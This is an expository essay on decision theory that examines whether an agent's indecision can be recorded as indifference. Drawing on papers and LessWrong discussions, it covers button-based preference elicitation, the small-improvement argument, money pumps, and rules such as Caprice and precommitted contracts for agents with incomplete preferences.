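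Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, gives an example with more people. On a small island, half the residents like vegetarian and four-cheese pizza equally and prefer both to ham. The other half like ham and four-cheese equally and prefer both to vegetarian. The only pizza maker wants to reduce the menu to one pizza and keeps whichever sells best. Suppose that 40 of the 50 residents in the first half order vegetarian and 10 order four-cheese, while in the second half 30 order ham and 20 order four-cheese. Vegetarian wins with 40 orders, against 30 for each of the others. Half the island is left with its least favourite pizza, although everyone would have been happy with four-cheese. Bouacida finds that the pizza maker drops four-cheese in a third of the possible ways the residents could break their ties.

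### Paying the agent to press the random button

One way to deal with indifferent selection is to give an indifferent agent a reason to press the random button. Suppose the button adds a small bonus of utility e, whichever world it brings about. If A and B are both worth 7 and e is 1, pressing the random button is worth 8, so the agent will press it.

The bonus also attracts agents that aren't indifferent. Let a be the utility of A and b the utility of B, with a at least as high as b. The agent presses the random button when

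(a + b)/2 + e > a,

which simplifies to a − b < 2e. So the agent presses it whenever the two utilities differ by less than twice the bonus. With a bonus of 1, worlds worth 7.5 and 7 produce a tie in the record, although the agent strictly prefers the first. Worlds worth 10 and 6 still produce a strict preference, because the random button is worth only 9.

These false ties don't fit together into an ordering. Take three worlds, A, B and C, with utilities of 0, 1.5e and 3e. A and B differ by 1.5e, as do B and C. This is less than 2e, so the agent presses the random button for both pairs. But A and C differ by 3e, so the agent presses the button for C. The recorded preferences are A ∼ B, B ∼ C and C ≻ A, which breaks the rule that two equally ranked options must compare the same way with any third. The cups of coffee with one extra grain of sugar produced the same pattern because the drinker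 couldn't taste the difference between neighbouring cups. This agent knows exactly how the three worlds compare, but gives up a little utility to collect the bonus.

A smaller bonus produces fewer false ties. If there are finitely many worlds and the smallest difference between any two unequal utilities is 0.5, then any bonus below 0.25 gives a correct record. But the experimenter would need to know that difference to choose the bonus, and was supposed to learn the agent's preferences from the buttons. If the utilities can be arbitrarily close together, no bonus is small enough for every pair.

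Charging the agent for pressing the random button has the opposite effect. The button is then worth less than the better world, or less than either world if the two are equal, so the agent never presses it. Bouacida notes that several earlier experiments made it costly for subjects to choose more than one option, so an indifferent subject did best by selecting just one. The table shows how payments of one unit of utility affect the agent's choice.

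| Payment for the random button | A worth 7, B worth 7 | A worth 7.5, B worth 7 | A worth 10, B worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | any button | A | A |
| bonus of 1 | random button | random button | A |
| charge of 1 | A or B | A | A |

Bouacida tested a bonus on 214 subjects, who chose among four paid tasks: addition, spell-checking, copying and memory. They could select several tasks, and a random draw decided which of these they would do. Each subject chose from every possible set of tasks at least twice, once with no bonus and once with a bonus of one cent for selecting more tasks.

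Combining the two rounds of the three-button test would settle many of the pairs. If an expected-utility maximiser presses the random button without a bonus, the two worlds are tied. If it doesn't press the button even with a bonus, its preference is strict. If it presses the button only with a bonus, the pair remains uncertain, because the two worlds could be equal or merely close. Bouacida found the full set of best options in every menu for 18% of subjects, and upper and lower limits on these sets for another 40%.

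When there was no bonus, only 15% of the subjects always selected a single task. The rest selected several at least once, although in theory an indifferent agent has no reason to do so. The random button is therefore more useful with people than the calculation suggests, provided they selected several tasks because they ranked them as equal.

If A and B are world states, the bonus would be part of the state, so the random button would choose between slightly better versions of A and B. The bonus might also add more utility to one than to the other, since a dollar might be worth much less to someone in a world where the only food is peach ice cream. Savage suggested attaching the small bonus to A or B itself, which would at least avoid paying the agent to randomise.

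### The role of expected utility

The lottery reading relies on an assumption of expected utility theory, that the agent values the random button at the average of the two utilities. But the buttons were supposed to help justify a utility function over world states by establishing the completeness axiom. If we need the conclusion of the utility theorem to interpret the random button, the button can't be part of an independent argument for the axiom.

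Without a bonus, the interpretation needs only the weaker assumption that an agent that prefers A to B also prefers A to a 50–50 draw between them. This follows from the independence axiom, because having A for certain is the same as a 50–50 draw between A and A, and replacing one A with B makes the draw worse. But independence is itself one of the axioms in question, and an agent that likes randomising for its own sake may violate it. With a bonus, the interpretation requires more, because the condition a − b < 2e compares differences in utility, which are meaningful only if the utility theorem already applies to the agent.

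The argument also relies on completeness. If the agent strictly preferred A, independence would lead it to choose A over the random button, and the same goes for B. So pressing the random button shows that the agent strictly prefers neither world. To conclude that it ranks them as equal, we also need completeness, which rules out the possibility that it has no ranking of them at all. Danan makes this assumption explicitly. He regards it as fairly harmless for behavioural preferences, since it means only that the agent would select something from any pair. He acknowledges that many people find it restrictive for cognitive preferences, because it requires a judgement about every pair. He adopts it so that behavioural and cognitive preferences can differ only because of indifferent selection.

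It can be reasonable to assume a theory while measuring something and then test the theory's predictions. Mosteller and Nogee did this with expected utility theory, which, as Moscati notes, already requires preferences over every pair of gambles. They used the utilities they had measured with simple gambles to predict how the same people would respond to more complicated ones. The predictions were less accurate than they had hoped but generally in the right direction, and the two concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that people maximise expected utility. Their evidence came from fifteen people betting small sums, and it could have turned out differently. The button definition, by contrast, was supposed to make preferences over all world states complete by construction, without evidence about the agent.

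## Whether indecision can be counted as indifference

In the LessWrong thread, AK objected to counting two worlds as equal whenever the agent chooses at random or runs out of time. With indifference, if A ∼ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C, but this need not hold when the agent is unable to decide between A and B. Treating indecision as indifference while assuming transitivity therefore leads to "a contradiction or a trivial case". AK saw a similar problem with random choice, unless the agent chooses at random because it ranks the worlds as equal. AK hoped to add a proof to the comment, and a short one is enough.

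### Two ties and a dollar

Let A be the world where the only food is peach ice cream, and B the world where Shakespeare never existed. Let A+ be the same as A, except that somebody has an extra dollar. A small, clear improvement like this is called a sweetening. Suppose that AK prefers A+ to A but can't rank either against B. This is plausible, because an extra dollar is unlikely to decide the choice for someone who has no idea how to weigh Shakespeare against nearly all foods.

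If we count indecision as a tie, we record:

- A ∼ B, because AK can't decide
- B ∼ A+, because AK can't decide here either
- A+ ≻ A, because AK prefers the extra dollar

The two ties give A ≽ B and B ≽ A+, so A ≽ A+ by transitivity. This contradicts A+ ≻ A, which means that A ≽ A+ is false.

We could avoid it by recording A and A+ as a tie, but the same reasoning applies to any strict preference. If the agent prefers X to Y and can't rank some third world against either, then X and Y have to tie. If every strict preference has a third world like this, the record is transitive only if all worlds tie. That record is complete, but it contains nothing about what the agent wants. AK didn't explain what the trivial case was, but this is a natural candidate. Another is an agent that is never undecided, so the rule about indecision never applies.

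A false tie can also create false strict preferences. Let D be a world without Shakespeare or Marlowe, and suppose that AK prefers B to D. If we record A ∼ B, transitivity implies A ≻ D, although AK may have no idea how to compare A and D either. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a study of the French platform for university admissions, makes the general point that recording a tie is more constraining than recording incomparability, because indifference is information about how someone ranks two things, whereas incomparability is a lack of information.

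### When recorded ties form an ordering

The general result assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that the agent never strictly prefers both X to Y and Y to X. The recording rule is to write X ≽ Y unless the agent strictly prefers Y to X. This records all the agent's strict preferences and a tie between every other pair of worlds.

The record is then always complete, because a pair could be missing only if the agent strictly preferred each world to the other, which we have ruled out.

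The record is transitive exactly when "neither preferred" is transitive, that is, when an agent that prefers neither of X and Y, and neither of Y and Z, also prefers neither of X and Z.

This condition is necessary. Suppose the record is transitive and the agent has no preference between X and Y and none between Y and Z. The record then contains X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, so it contains X ≽ Z. It also contains Z ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, so it contains Z ≽ X. The agent therefore has no preference between X and Z.

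To see that it is sufficient, suppose that "neither preferred" is transitive but the record is not. Then for some three worlds the record contains X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z but not X ≽ Z, which means that the agent strictly prefers Z to X. There are four possibilities, and all of them lead to a contradiction:

- **X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z.** Then X ≻ Z, which contradicts Z ≻ X.
- **X ≻ Y, and neither of Y and Z is preferred.** Since Z ≻ X and X ≻ Y, the agent prefers Z to Y after all.
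- **Neither of X and Y is preferred, and Y ≻ Z.** Since Y ≻ Z and Z ≻ X, the agent prefers Y to X after all.
- **Neither of X and Y is preferred, and neither of Y and Z.** Then neither of X and Z is preferred, which contradicts Z ≻ X.

When the condition holds, the worlds fall into levels. The agent prefers every world on a higher level to every world on a lower one, and has no preference between worlds on the same level. AK's three worlds can't be arranged this way, because B would have to be on the same level as both A and A+, which are on different levels.

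There are 27 possible records for three worlds, and 13 of them are orderings. One ordering ties all three worlds, six tie two worlds and put the third above or below them, and six rank all three without ties. Of the other 14 records, eight contain strict preferences that aren't transitive. The remaining six have AK's pattern, in which one world is strictly preferred to another and the third is tied with both. An agent with transitive strict preferences can therefore produce 19 records, six of which are not orderings. The proportion that are not orderings grows with the number of worlds.

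| Worlds | Possible records | Records with transitive strict preferences | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 13 |
| 4 | 729 | 219 | 75 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 4,231 | 541 |

With five worlds, only about 13% of the patterns of transitive strict preference give an ordering when we record every other pair as a tie. This is a share of patterns, and we have no reason to think real agents are equally likely to have each one.

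A shopper may prefer two apples and a pear to one apple and a pear, but be unable to rank either basket against three pears, which offer more pears but no apples. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) notes that similar preferences over three goods are transitive but incomplete, and that recording the unranked pairs as ties makes them complete but no longer transitive.

### Defining indifference as the absence of a preference

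Someone could still define indifference as strictly preferring neither option. Savage did something similar in his 1954 theory of decisions. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), he discussed the difficulty of distinguishing indifference from incompleteness, then chose "is not preferred to" as his basic relation. Completeness follows immediately, because two options can't each be strictly preferred to the other. But completeness then means much less than AK took it to mean, and the rest of that content has to come from transitivity.

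This is easy to miss. In another LessWrong thread, one participant asked how an agent could possibly violate completeness, which they took to mean only that the agent prefers A, prefers B, or doesn't prefer either. Someone gave the example of an agent that hasn't considered the options before and lacks the time to evaluate them properly.

Later, another commenter proposed reading A ≻ B as "definitely choose A when given the choice between A and B". An agent would then be indifferent whenever it had no strict preference either way, including when it was unsure which to choose. Completeness would rule out only strictly preferring A to B and also B to A, which the commenter compared to a two-step preference cycle.

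The commenter then posted a correction. Suppose an agent has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C and X ≻ Y ≻ Z, but can't compare anything in one chain with anything in the other. If the missing comparisons count as ties, then A ∼ X and X ≻ Y, so transitivity requires A ≻ Y, but the agent doesn't prefer A to Y. The commenter concluded that a failure of completeness under the usual definition becomes a failure of transitivity under the new one. The original argument had defended transitivity only for strict preference, and the commenter doubted that a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own ranking, could also justify it for ties.

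Some researchers allow ties to be intransitive. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), each person compares two items and either prefers one or is indecisive. The paper represents indecision with the symbol for a tie and calls the preferences complete because each person gives exactly one response to each pair. It doesn't assume the preferences are transitive, since people may have an underlying utility function but consider other factors that leave them undecided.

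Counting indecision as indifference is a consistent way to describe choices. *Matching with Incomplete Preferences* (2022) points out that if we start from choice data and allow intransitive preferences, we can't distinguish incomparability from indifference. Its example is a student, Anita, who prefers one college to another and can't rank a third against either. Her choices fit both a description with two gaps in her preferences and one with two ties that violate transitivity.

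The button proposal can't use the second description, because the proposal is supposed to define a preference ordering. Such ties also couldn't lead to a utility function. If Anita's third college had the same utility as each of the other two, those two would have the same utility as each other, and she wouldn't prefer one to the other.

### The random button with two utility functions

An agent with complete preferences that maximises expected utility presses the random button only when the two worlds are tied. The result is different if the agent's preferences are incomplete. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) explains that the dominant approach is to give such an agent a set of utility functions. One option then counts as at least as good as another only if every function in the set assigns it at least as high an expected value, as with the cocoa drinker's two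 functions.

Suppose that the agent has one utility function for literature and another for food, and has no fixed way to weigh them against each other. Shakespeare exists in A but the food is terrible, so its utilities are (10, 0). In B they are (0, 10). The random button gives a 50% chance of each, so its expected utilities are

0.5 × (10, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 10) = (5, 5).

| Button | Literature | Food |
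|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| Random | 5 | 5 |

The random button is worse than A for literature and better for food. Compared with B, it is better for literature and worse for food. So it is incomparable with both, just as A and B are incomparable with each other. If the agent avoids only buttons that are worse than some other button, it may press any of the three. An agent that ranks the two worlds as equal, with utilities of (7, 7) for both, may also press any of the three. Pressing the random button is therefore compatible with both indifference and incomparability.

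Sweetening A slightly doesn't change how it compares with B. If a dollar adds 1 to both utilities, then A+ is (11, 1), which is still worse than B for food. To be at least as good as B on both functions, A would have to improve by 10 on each, to (20, 10).

Averaging the two functions produces a complete ordering, with 5 for A, 5 for B and 6 for A+, but it attributes to the agent a preference for A+ over B that it doesn't have. The agent hasn't chosen to weight the functions equally, and giving food twice the weight of literature, which it hasn't chosen either, would put B above A+.

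One can also object that this model lets the agent prefer a random draw between A and B to a third world, C, without preferring either possible result to C. Let C be a mediocre world with utilities of (4, 4). The random button is better than C on both functions, so the agent strictly prefers it to C. But A has worse food than C and B has worse literature, so neither is better than C.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, which rules this out. It requires that if someone prefers one lottery to another, they prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich set of options, and it suggests exploring theories that reject independence. An agent that followed such a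 theory might not value the random button at (5, 5), so we would need to know how it evaluates lotteries to interpret its press.

### Not caring and not knowing

In *Objections to the VNM utility theorem, part 2*, MacIver (2013) distinguishes not caring about the difference between two outcomes from lacking the information to tell which one you prefer. People call both indifference, and someone might pick at random in either case, but treating them as the same makes preferences intransitive.

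MacIver's example is a school in a poor area that can spend money on teachers or on lunches. The only aim is to maximise the number of students who get at least one B. With 50 students, one teacher and 20 lunches is clearly better than two teachers and no lunches. If we take the lunches away one at a time, the first plan eventually becomes worse than the second. But there is a fairly large range in which we don't know which plan is better, so we can't point to a particular lunch at which the comparison changes.

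Suppose eight and nine lunches are both in this region. We can't rank either plan against having two teachers, but we know nine lunches are better than eight. The extra lunch corresponds to the extra dollar in AK's example.

The school already has a utility function, the number of students with a B. It can't rank the plans because nobody knows what grades they will produce. Paul Crowley objected in the comments that if we assign a probability to each result, we can calculate the expected number of Bs for every plan and rank them all. MacIver answered that these probabilities would be little better than guesses, and that finding good ones would take longer than the decision allows. He wrote that a decision procedure that has timed out is different from one that has returned indifference.

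Crowley also said that the utility theorem applies only to agents with unlimited reasoning ability. MacIver replied that even an infinitely fast computer might lack the evidence it needed. Missing evidence seems a less serious problem for world states than for schools, because a full description of a world would include the students' grades, and an agent that could read all of it wouldn't have to predict them. But the agent might still run out of time before working out which world it preferred.

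People can also be undecided when they have all the relevant facts. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes indifference from conflict, in which a person's values favour different options. It cites an interview about whether to give a kidney to a patient who would live 10 more years and has one dependent, or to one who would live 20 more years and has none. If a person has to choose while conflicted, the answer looks the same as a decisive judgement.

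The paper argues that it is useful to distinguish conflict from indifference when looking for a policy that people can agree on, because there is flexibility where people are indifferent, but conflicted people find the question morally difficult. A hospital could do whatever is convenient when people are indifferent, but a conflicted person might strongly object to this.

### The small-improvement argument

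Philosophers use AK's pattern to argue that some options are incomparable. Suppose someone strictly prefers neither A to B nor B to A, prefers A+ to A, and doesn't prefer A+ to B. If A and B were tied, the person would have to prefer A+ to B. So A and B aren't tied, and since neither is preferred, the person has no ranking of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces this argument about preferences to a hint in Savage's 1954 work. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Joseph Raz later applied the same reasoning to how good options are. In his example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the two can't be equally good.

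Raz turned this into a general test, which Andersson and Herlitz quote in *Value Incommensurability*. By this test, two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than only one of them. Ruth Chang, who named the small-improvement argument, puts the same reasoning in terms of whatever considerations matter for the comparison.

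*Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, by Bales, Cohen and Handfield, describes a case in which your mother is about to die in a flood and your father in an avalanche, and you can save only one of them. You have no preference about which. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, but not of avalanche victims. You would like the counselling, so saving your father is now slightly better than it was before. If you had ranked the two rescues as equal, you would now be rationally required to save your father, but for at least some people that is implausible.

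Bales and his co-authors make the same argument about a choice between bowling and a picnic. Someone with no preference between the two may still have none after the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents. They call two options equal only if neither is better and both compare in the same way with every other option. This is why a single sweetening can show that two options aren't equal, and why lacking a preference between them isn't enough to show that they are.

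The argument relies on transitivity, however, and *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* shows that one can instead assume completeness and derive a failure of transitivity. If the person's preferences are complete, A and B must be tied because the person prefers neither, and A+ and B must be tied for the same reason. But the person prefers A+ to A, so transitivity fails. Both versions use the same judgements about the three options. The paper concludes that the small-improvement argument doesn't settle which axiom to give up, and that we need some independent reason to prefer transitivity or completeness.

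Anyone who counts indecision as a tie has already assumed completeness, so the reverse argument applies to them directly. They can keep counting it as a tie and accept that transitivity fails, but then the button presses don't define a preference ordering.

Other critics have questioned whether anyone should accept all the premises. Gustafsson and Espinoza argued that the two main premises conflict, according to *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011), which replies that modifying one of them avoids the conflict.

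### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Someone could accept the judgements about A, A+ and B but deny that they reveal a gap. Perhaps AK has a complete ranking but hasn't found it yet.

Counting indecision as indifference would save completeness, but it wouldn't justify the recorded ties. Suppose A is worth 50 to the agent, A+ is worth 50.001, and the record ties B with both. B has only one value, so at least one of those ties is false. If B could be worth anything between 40 and 60, both are almost certainly false. *Matching with Incomplete Preferences* similarly describes indifference as a "knife edge" because a small improvement to either option would normally end it.

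Ignorance may not explain every hard comparison. Andersson and Herlitz doubt that studying the alternatives or consulting experts would settle whether music is a higher art than sculpture. One could answer that there is an exact point at which two artists are equally good, but nobody can discover it. This answer is hard to refute because no number of failed attempts to find the point would count against it.

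Another reply appeals to vagueness. Some people are borderline cases of baldness, and counting their hairs doesn't settle whether they are bald. John Broome and others argue that "better than" has borderline cases too. If so, it may be neither true nor false that A is better than B. Incomparability instead requires that A is definitely not better than B, worse than B or equally good. Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument* that the argument doesn't distinguish vagueness from incomparability.

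According to one common theory of vagueness, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise. Each way of making "better than" precise gives a complete ranking of the three worlds, with A+ above A. B may be above both, below both, between them, or tied with one of them, but it can't be tied with both. So even if vagueness explains why AK can't decide, no precise version of AK's preferences makes both recorded ties correct.

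Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument depends on a principle about comparisons that he calls the collapsing principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers have offered many counterexamples to this principle.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that A is neither better nor worse than B, and that they aren't equally good, but denies that they must be incomparable. She argues that they can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her example compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly worse than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to this last sculptor. Chang thinks that a small difference of a single kind can't turn a comparable pair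 into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

Critics have questioned that step. But even if Chang is right, parity doesn't support the tie rule, because two things on a par are not equally good. It also doesn't restore completeness as the utility theorem defines it, since neither thing is at least as good as the other.

### Thresholds too coarse for a dollar

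The dollar may also be too small to make a difference. Andersson and Herlitz describe Nien-hê Hsieh's proposal that values are "clumpy", meaning they sort things into groups instead of placing them on a fine scale. Letter grades work like this, since essays marked 81 and 84 might both get a B. If options A, A+ and B are in the same clump, they are equally good, and the ties between them are genuine and transitive.

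This reply is the most favourable to counting indecision as indifference. But it requires A and A+ to be equally good, and AK could reasonably insist that a world with an extra dollar is better. It also fails at the edge of a clump, because if the dollar moved A into a higher clump, A+ would be better than B.

Another suggestion is that the agent has precise utilities but notices only differences above a certain size. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) argues that small differences in utility typically don't show up as preferences, and that the resulting coarse preferences can be intransitive even if the original ones are transitive. The preferences of the coffee drinker who can't taste one extra grain of sugar can be intransitive in the same way.

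A single threshold doesn't explain AK's example very well. Suppose the agent notices differences of at least 1, and A is worth 50. It notices the extra dollar in A+, so A+ must be worth at least 51. It doesn't notice a difference between B and either of them, so B must be worth more than 50 and less than 51. In general, B has to lie strictly between A and A+, so the agent would have to value the loss of Shakespeare and the loss of nearly all foods within a dollar of each other, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. A more plausible threshold would be low for worlds that are almost identical and much higher for worlds that differ in many ways. The ties would still be intransitive, because the agent would notice the dollar only when comparing A with A+.

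*Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) gives a simple model of agents with different thresholds for distinguishing between n alternatives, ranked from best to worst. An agent of type 1 can distinguish any two alternatives, an agent of type 2 only those at least two places apart, and so on up to type n. Each agent chooses at random among the alternatives on offer that it doesn't consider worse than any other on offer.

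With three alternatives, an agent of type 2 chooses at random between the best and the middle, and between the middle and the worst, but always chooses the best over the worst. If we record its random choices as ties, we get AK's contradiction. With n alternatives, the same happens for every type from 2 to n − 1. We get an ordering only for type 1 agents, who notice every difference, and type n agents, who notice none and so have all their choices recorded as ties.

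## What random choice costs over a sequence of offers

An agent that treats its undecided pairs as ties makes contradictory choices even if it sees each pair only once. When offers come one after another, choosing at random can also lose the agent something it wants. Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. selection*, shows that an agent that always randomises between incomparable options may make a series of decisions that loses it money. It can avoid these losses by deliberately selecting one of the options instead. When it ranks the options as equal, randomising leaves it no worse off than selecting.

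A chain like this is a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example set in 1955. You have an offer of a full professorship at $5,000, but you prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, so you pay the dean a $20 bribe to swap the contracts. There is also a third contract. If you prefer it to the second, and the first to the third, the dean can collect two more bribes and leave you with the contract you started with. You strictly prefer each swap when the dean proposes it. An agent with incomparable options is in a better position, because it doesn't object to the swaps but doesn't prefer them either.

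### Losing a dollar by tossing coins

As before, A is the peach ice cream world, B is the world without Shakespeare, and A+ is A with an extra dollar. The agent prefers A+ to A but can't rank either against B, and it tosses a fair coin whenever it has no ranking. The agent can't trade worlds directly, so suppose a dial points to one of them, and the world it points to after the last offer comes about. The dial starts at A+. A trader offers to turn it to B, and then offers to turn it to A.

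1. The agent can't rank A+ against B, so it tosses a coin. Half the time it keeps A+, and then it also refuses A, which it likes less.
2. If it accepted B, it can't rank B against A either, so it tosses the coin again. Half the time it accepts A.

The agent has a 1/2 chance of ending with A+, a 1/4 chance of ending with B, and a 1/4 chance of ending with A. If it ends with A, it is a dollar worse off than if it had refused both offers.

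A trader can make the loss more likely by repeating each offer. If the trader makes each offer up to three times and the agent tosses a new coin each time, the agent accepts B with probability 7/8 and then A with probability 7/8. It therefore loses the dollar with probability 49/64, or about 77%. With up to five attempts at each offer, the probability is about 94%.

Other ways of deciding give different results when the trader makes each offer once.

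| What the agent does when it has no ranking | Ends with A+ | Ends with B | Ends with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| tosses a coin at every offer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| always keeps what it has | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| always accepts the offer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| tosses one coin at the start, to favour or reject B throughout | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The agent that always accepts loses the dollar every time, even though it never randomises, so deliberate selection helps only if the agent's selections are coordinated across offers. The agent that tosses one coin at the start acts at random but never loses the dollar. The risk of losing it comes from deciding each offer without regard to the others.

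### Why an indifferent agent is safe

Suppose instead that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking and tosses a coin only when two worlds tie. Let A be worth 50, A+ be worth 51, and B be worth b. The agent might trade A+ for B only if b is at least 51, and might then trade B for A only if b is at most 50. No number meets both conditions, so the trader can't get the dollar.

In longer sequences, too, each world the agent accepts is at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity the last world is at least as good as the first. Tossing a coin to break ties only moves the agent between equally good worlds. The undecided agent can end up worse off, because it accepts worlds that are merely not worse than the one it has, and two such steps can take it from A+ down to A.

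### Never choosing below a rejected option

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defends a simple policy in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 LessWrong post by John Wentworth and David Lorell. Under this policy, the agent never settles on an option that it likes strictly less than one it has turned down.

In the dollar example, the agent can still toss a coin between A+ and B. If it keeps A+, it refuses A later as before. If it takes B, it has turned down A+, and A is worse than A+, so it must refuse A and keep B. It ends with A+ or B, each half the time, and never with A.

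Keeping B doesn't go against the agent's preferences, since it doesn't prefer A to B. If strict preference is transitive, the policy also never forbids the better of two options while permitting the worse. If it forbids X because the agent has turned down something better, R, then any option worse than X is also worse than R and is forbidden too. The only remaining danger is that the agent runs out of permitted options. An agent that can foresee its later choices avoids this by not giving up R when doing so would leave it only worse options.

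An even simpler rule is to keep what you have unless someone offers an unambiguous improvement. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that agents with incomplete judgements can protect themselves this way. People tend to keep what they have, and behavioural economists usually explain this by assuming that a person's preferences change with their possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several agents, so we can no longer judge whether a decision makes the person better or worse off. The alternative explanation is that the person's preferences stay the same but are incomplete.

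An agent that keeps its current option unless it prefers the one offered can make intransitive choices without harming itself (Mandler 2005, *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*). If the dial starts at A, the agent keeps A when the trader offers B. If the dial starts at B, it keeps B when the trader offers A+. It would always take A+ over A. These choices form a cycle, but no sequence of trades leaves the agent worse off than when it started.

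### Whether disordered behaviour is exploitable

In the thread where AK asked about completeness, one commenter argued that an AI is exploitable unless its behaviour implies ordered preferences. If so, AK's strange worlds might matter after all, because a malicious person would have a reason to push the AI into choices it can't rank, even if that meant building nanobots to destroy peach ice cream.

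This warning applies to an agent that tosses a new coin for every offer. But the choices of an agent that keeps what it has also imply no ordering, and the malicious trader gains nothing from it. Another participant in the thread thought that people would soon notice someone money-pumping them and change their preferences to fit the utility theorem better. They could also keep their preferences and start remembering what they had turned down.

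Psy-Kosh (2009) argued in *How Not to be Stupid* that having incomparable states leads to self-defeating choices, but withdrew the argument in the same post. A commenter had pointed out that someone who knows about two successive exchanges can treat them as one exchange, from the first option to the last. Someone who doesn't know about the second exchange may do badly for lack of information, but that isn't irrational.

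In the dollar example, the agent doesn't need to know about the second offer in advance. It only has to remember, when the trader offers A, that it gave up A+. Foresight matters more when the trader offers an improvement. Suppose the dial starts at A and the trader offers B, then offers A+ only if the agent accepted B. An agent that refuses B ends with A, although it could have reached A+ by accepting both offers.

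Thornley therefore proposes a broader rule, which he calls Caprice after a similar rule of Brian Weatherson's. The agent compares whole sequences of trades, excludes any that ends with a worse result than another available sequence, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. In this case the rule excludes keeping A, because A+ is available. The agent has to take B, and may then keep it or trade it for A+.

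### Whether the agent has become complete

Another commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objected that the Caprice rule completes the agent's preferences over time. Whenever the agent decides between two options it can't rank, it in effect adds a preference, along with any others that this one implies. If so, the agent only delays forming a complete ranking.

Thornley accepted that the agent's choices move its preferences toward completeness. But they become complete only after the agent has been offered a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

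In the dollar example, once the agent has turned down A+ for B, it can no longer accept A, so it acts as if it preferred B to A. But it can still go back to A+, which isn't worse than anything it has turned down, and then return to B for the same reason. The gap between A+ and B stays open because only turning down something better than A+ or B would close it, and none of the three worlds is better than either. The agent could switch between them forever without losing anything.

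### Committing to a ranking in advance

Wentworth once wrote that there was nothing inherently wrong with an agent that would trade neither mushroom pizza for anchovy nor anchovy for mushroom. He changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?*, where he and Lorell argue that such an agent can do better, by its own preferences, if it commits in advance to a more complete ranking.

Their example is a pizza that the two of them have to share. They trade the pizza they have for another only if both prefer the new one. Cheese is the worst topping for both and sausage the best, and they assign these utilities to the three in between:

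| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. So as a pair they have AK's pattern of preferences, with mushroom as A, pepperoni as A+ and anchovy as B. They also follow Mandler's rule of staying put, so they never end up with a pizza that both like less than the one they started with. But they may be stuck with mushroom when they could have traded it for anchovy and then traded the anchovy for pepperoni.

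They could sign a contract in which John stops vetoing trades from mushroom to anchovy and David stops vetoing trades from anchovy to pepperoni. Whether David should sign depends on how often each trade comes up. Suppose they can trade mushroom for anchovy on 10 evenings out of 100 and anchovy for pepperoni on another 30. If they make every trade, David gains 2 on each of the 10 evenings and loses 1 on each of the 30, so he ends up 10 worse off.

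The solution is to randomise the contract so that David has a one in three chance of giving up his veto. On average, David and John then make 10 of the 30 trades from anchovy to pepperoni. Each gains 20 and loses 10, so both are 10 better off. They eat anchovy as often as before, but 10 mushroom pizzas have in effect become 10 pepperoni pizzas.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a contract of this kind is available whenever preferences have AK's pattern. Without that pattern, the options fall into levels and a utility function already describes the preferences. They conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them until it maximises utility. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and note that it could fail if John and David have different beliefs about which trades will come up.

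Thornley replied that the argument covers only agents that keep what they have. An agent that follows the Caprice rule and can see the later trade already accepts anchovy to get pepperoni, so it doesn't need a contract. An agent that can't see the later trade does miss an improvement, but only in the way someone misses one by not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. It doesn't know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley granted that a far-sighted designer might want to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but this doesn't show that the agent would complete them itself.

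Even the designer needs to know something about the trades ahead. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an offer of A+, so choosing A is a mistake. The other half of the time, choosing A would have led to an offer of B+, a sweetened version of B, so choosing B is a mistake. The probability of a mistake is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

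whatever p is. Committing the agent to A or to B doesn't help. If the first situation comes up 60% of the time, committing it to B reduces the probability of a mistake to 40%, but making the agent far-sighted could reduce it to zero.

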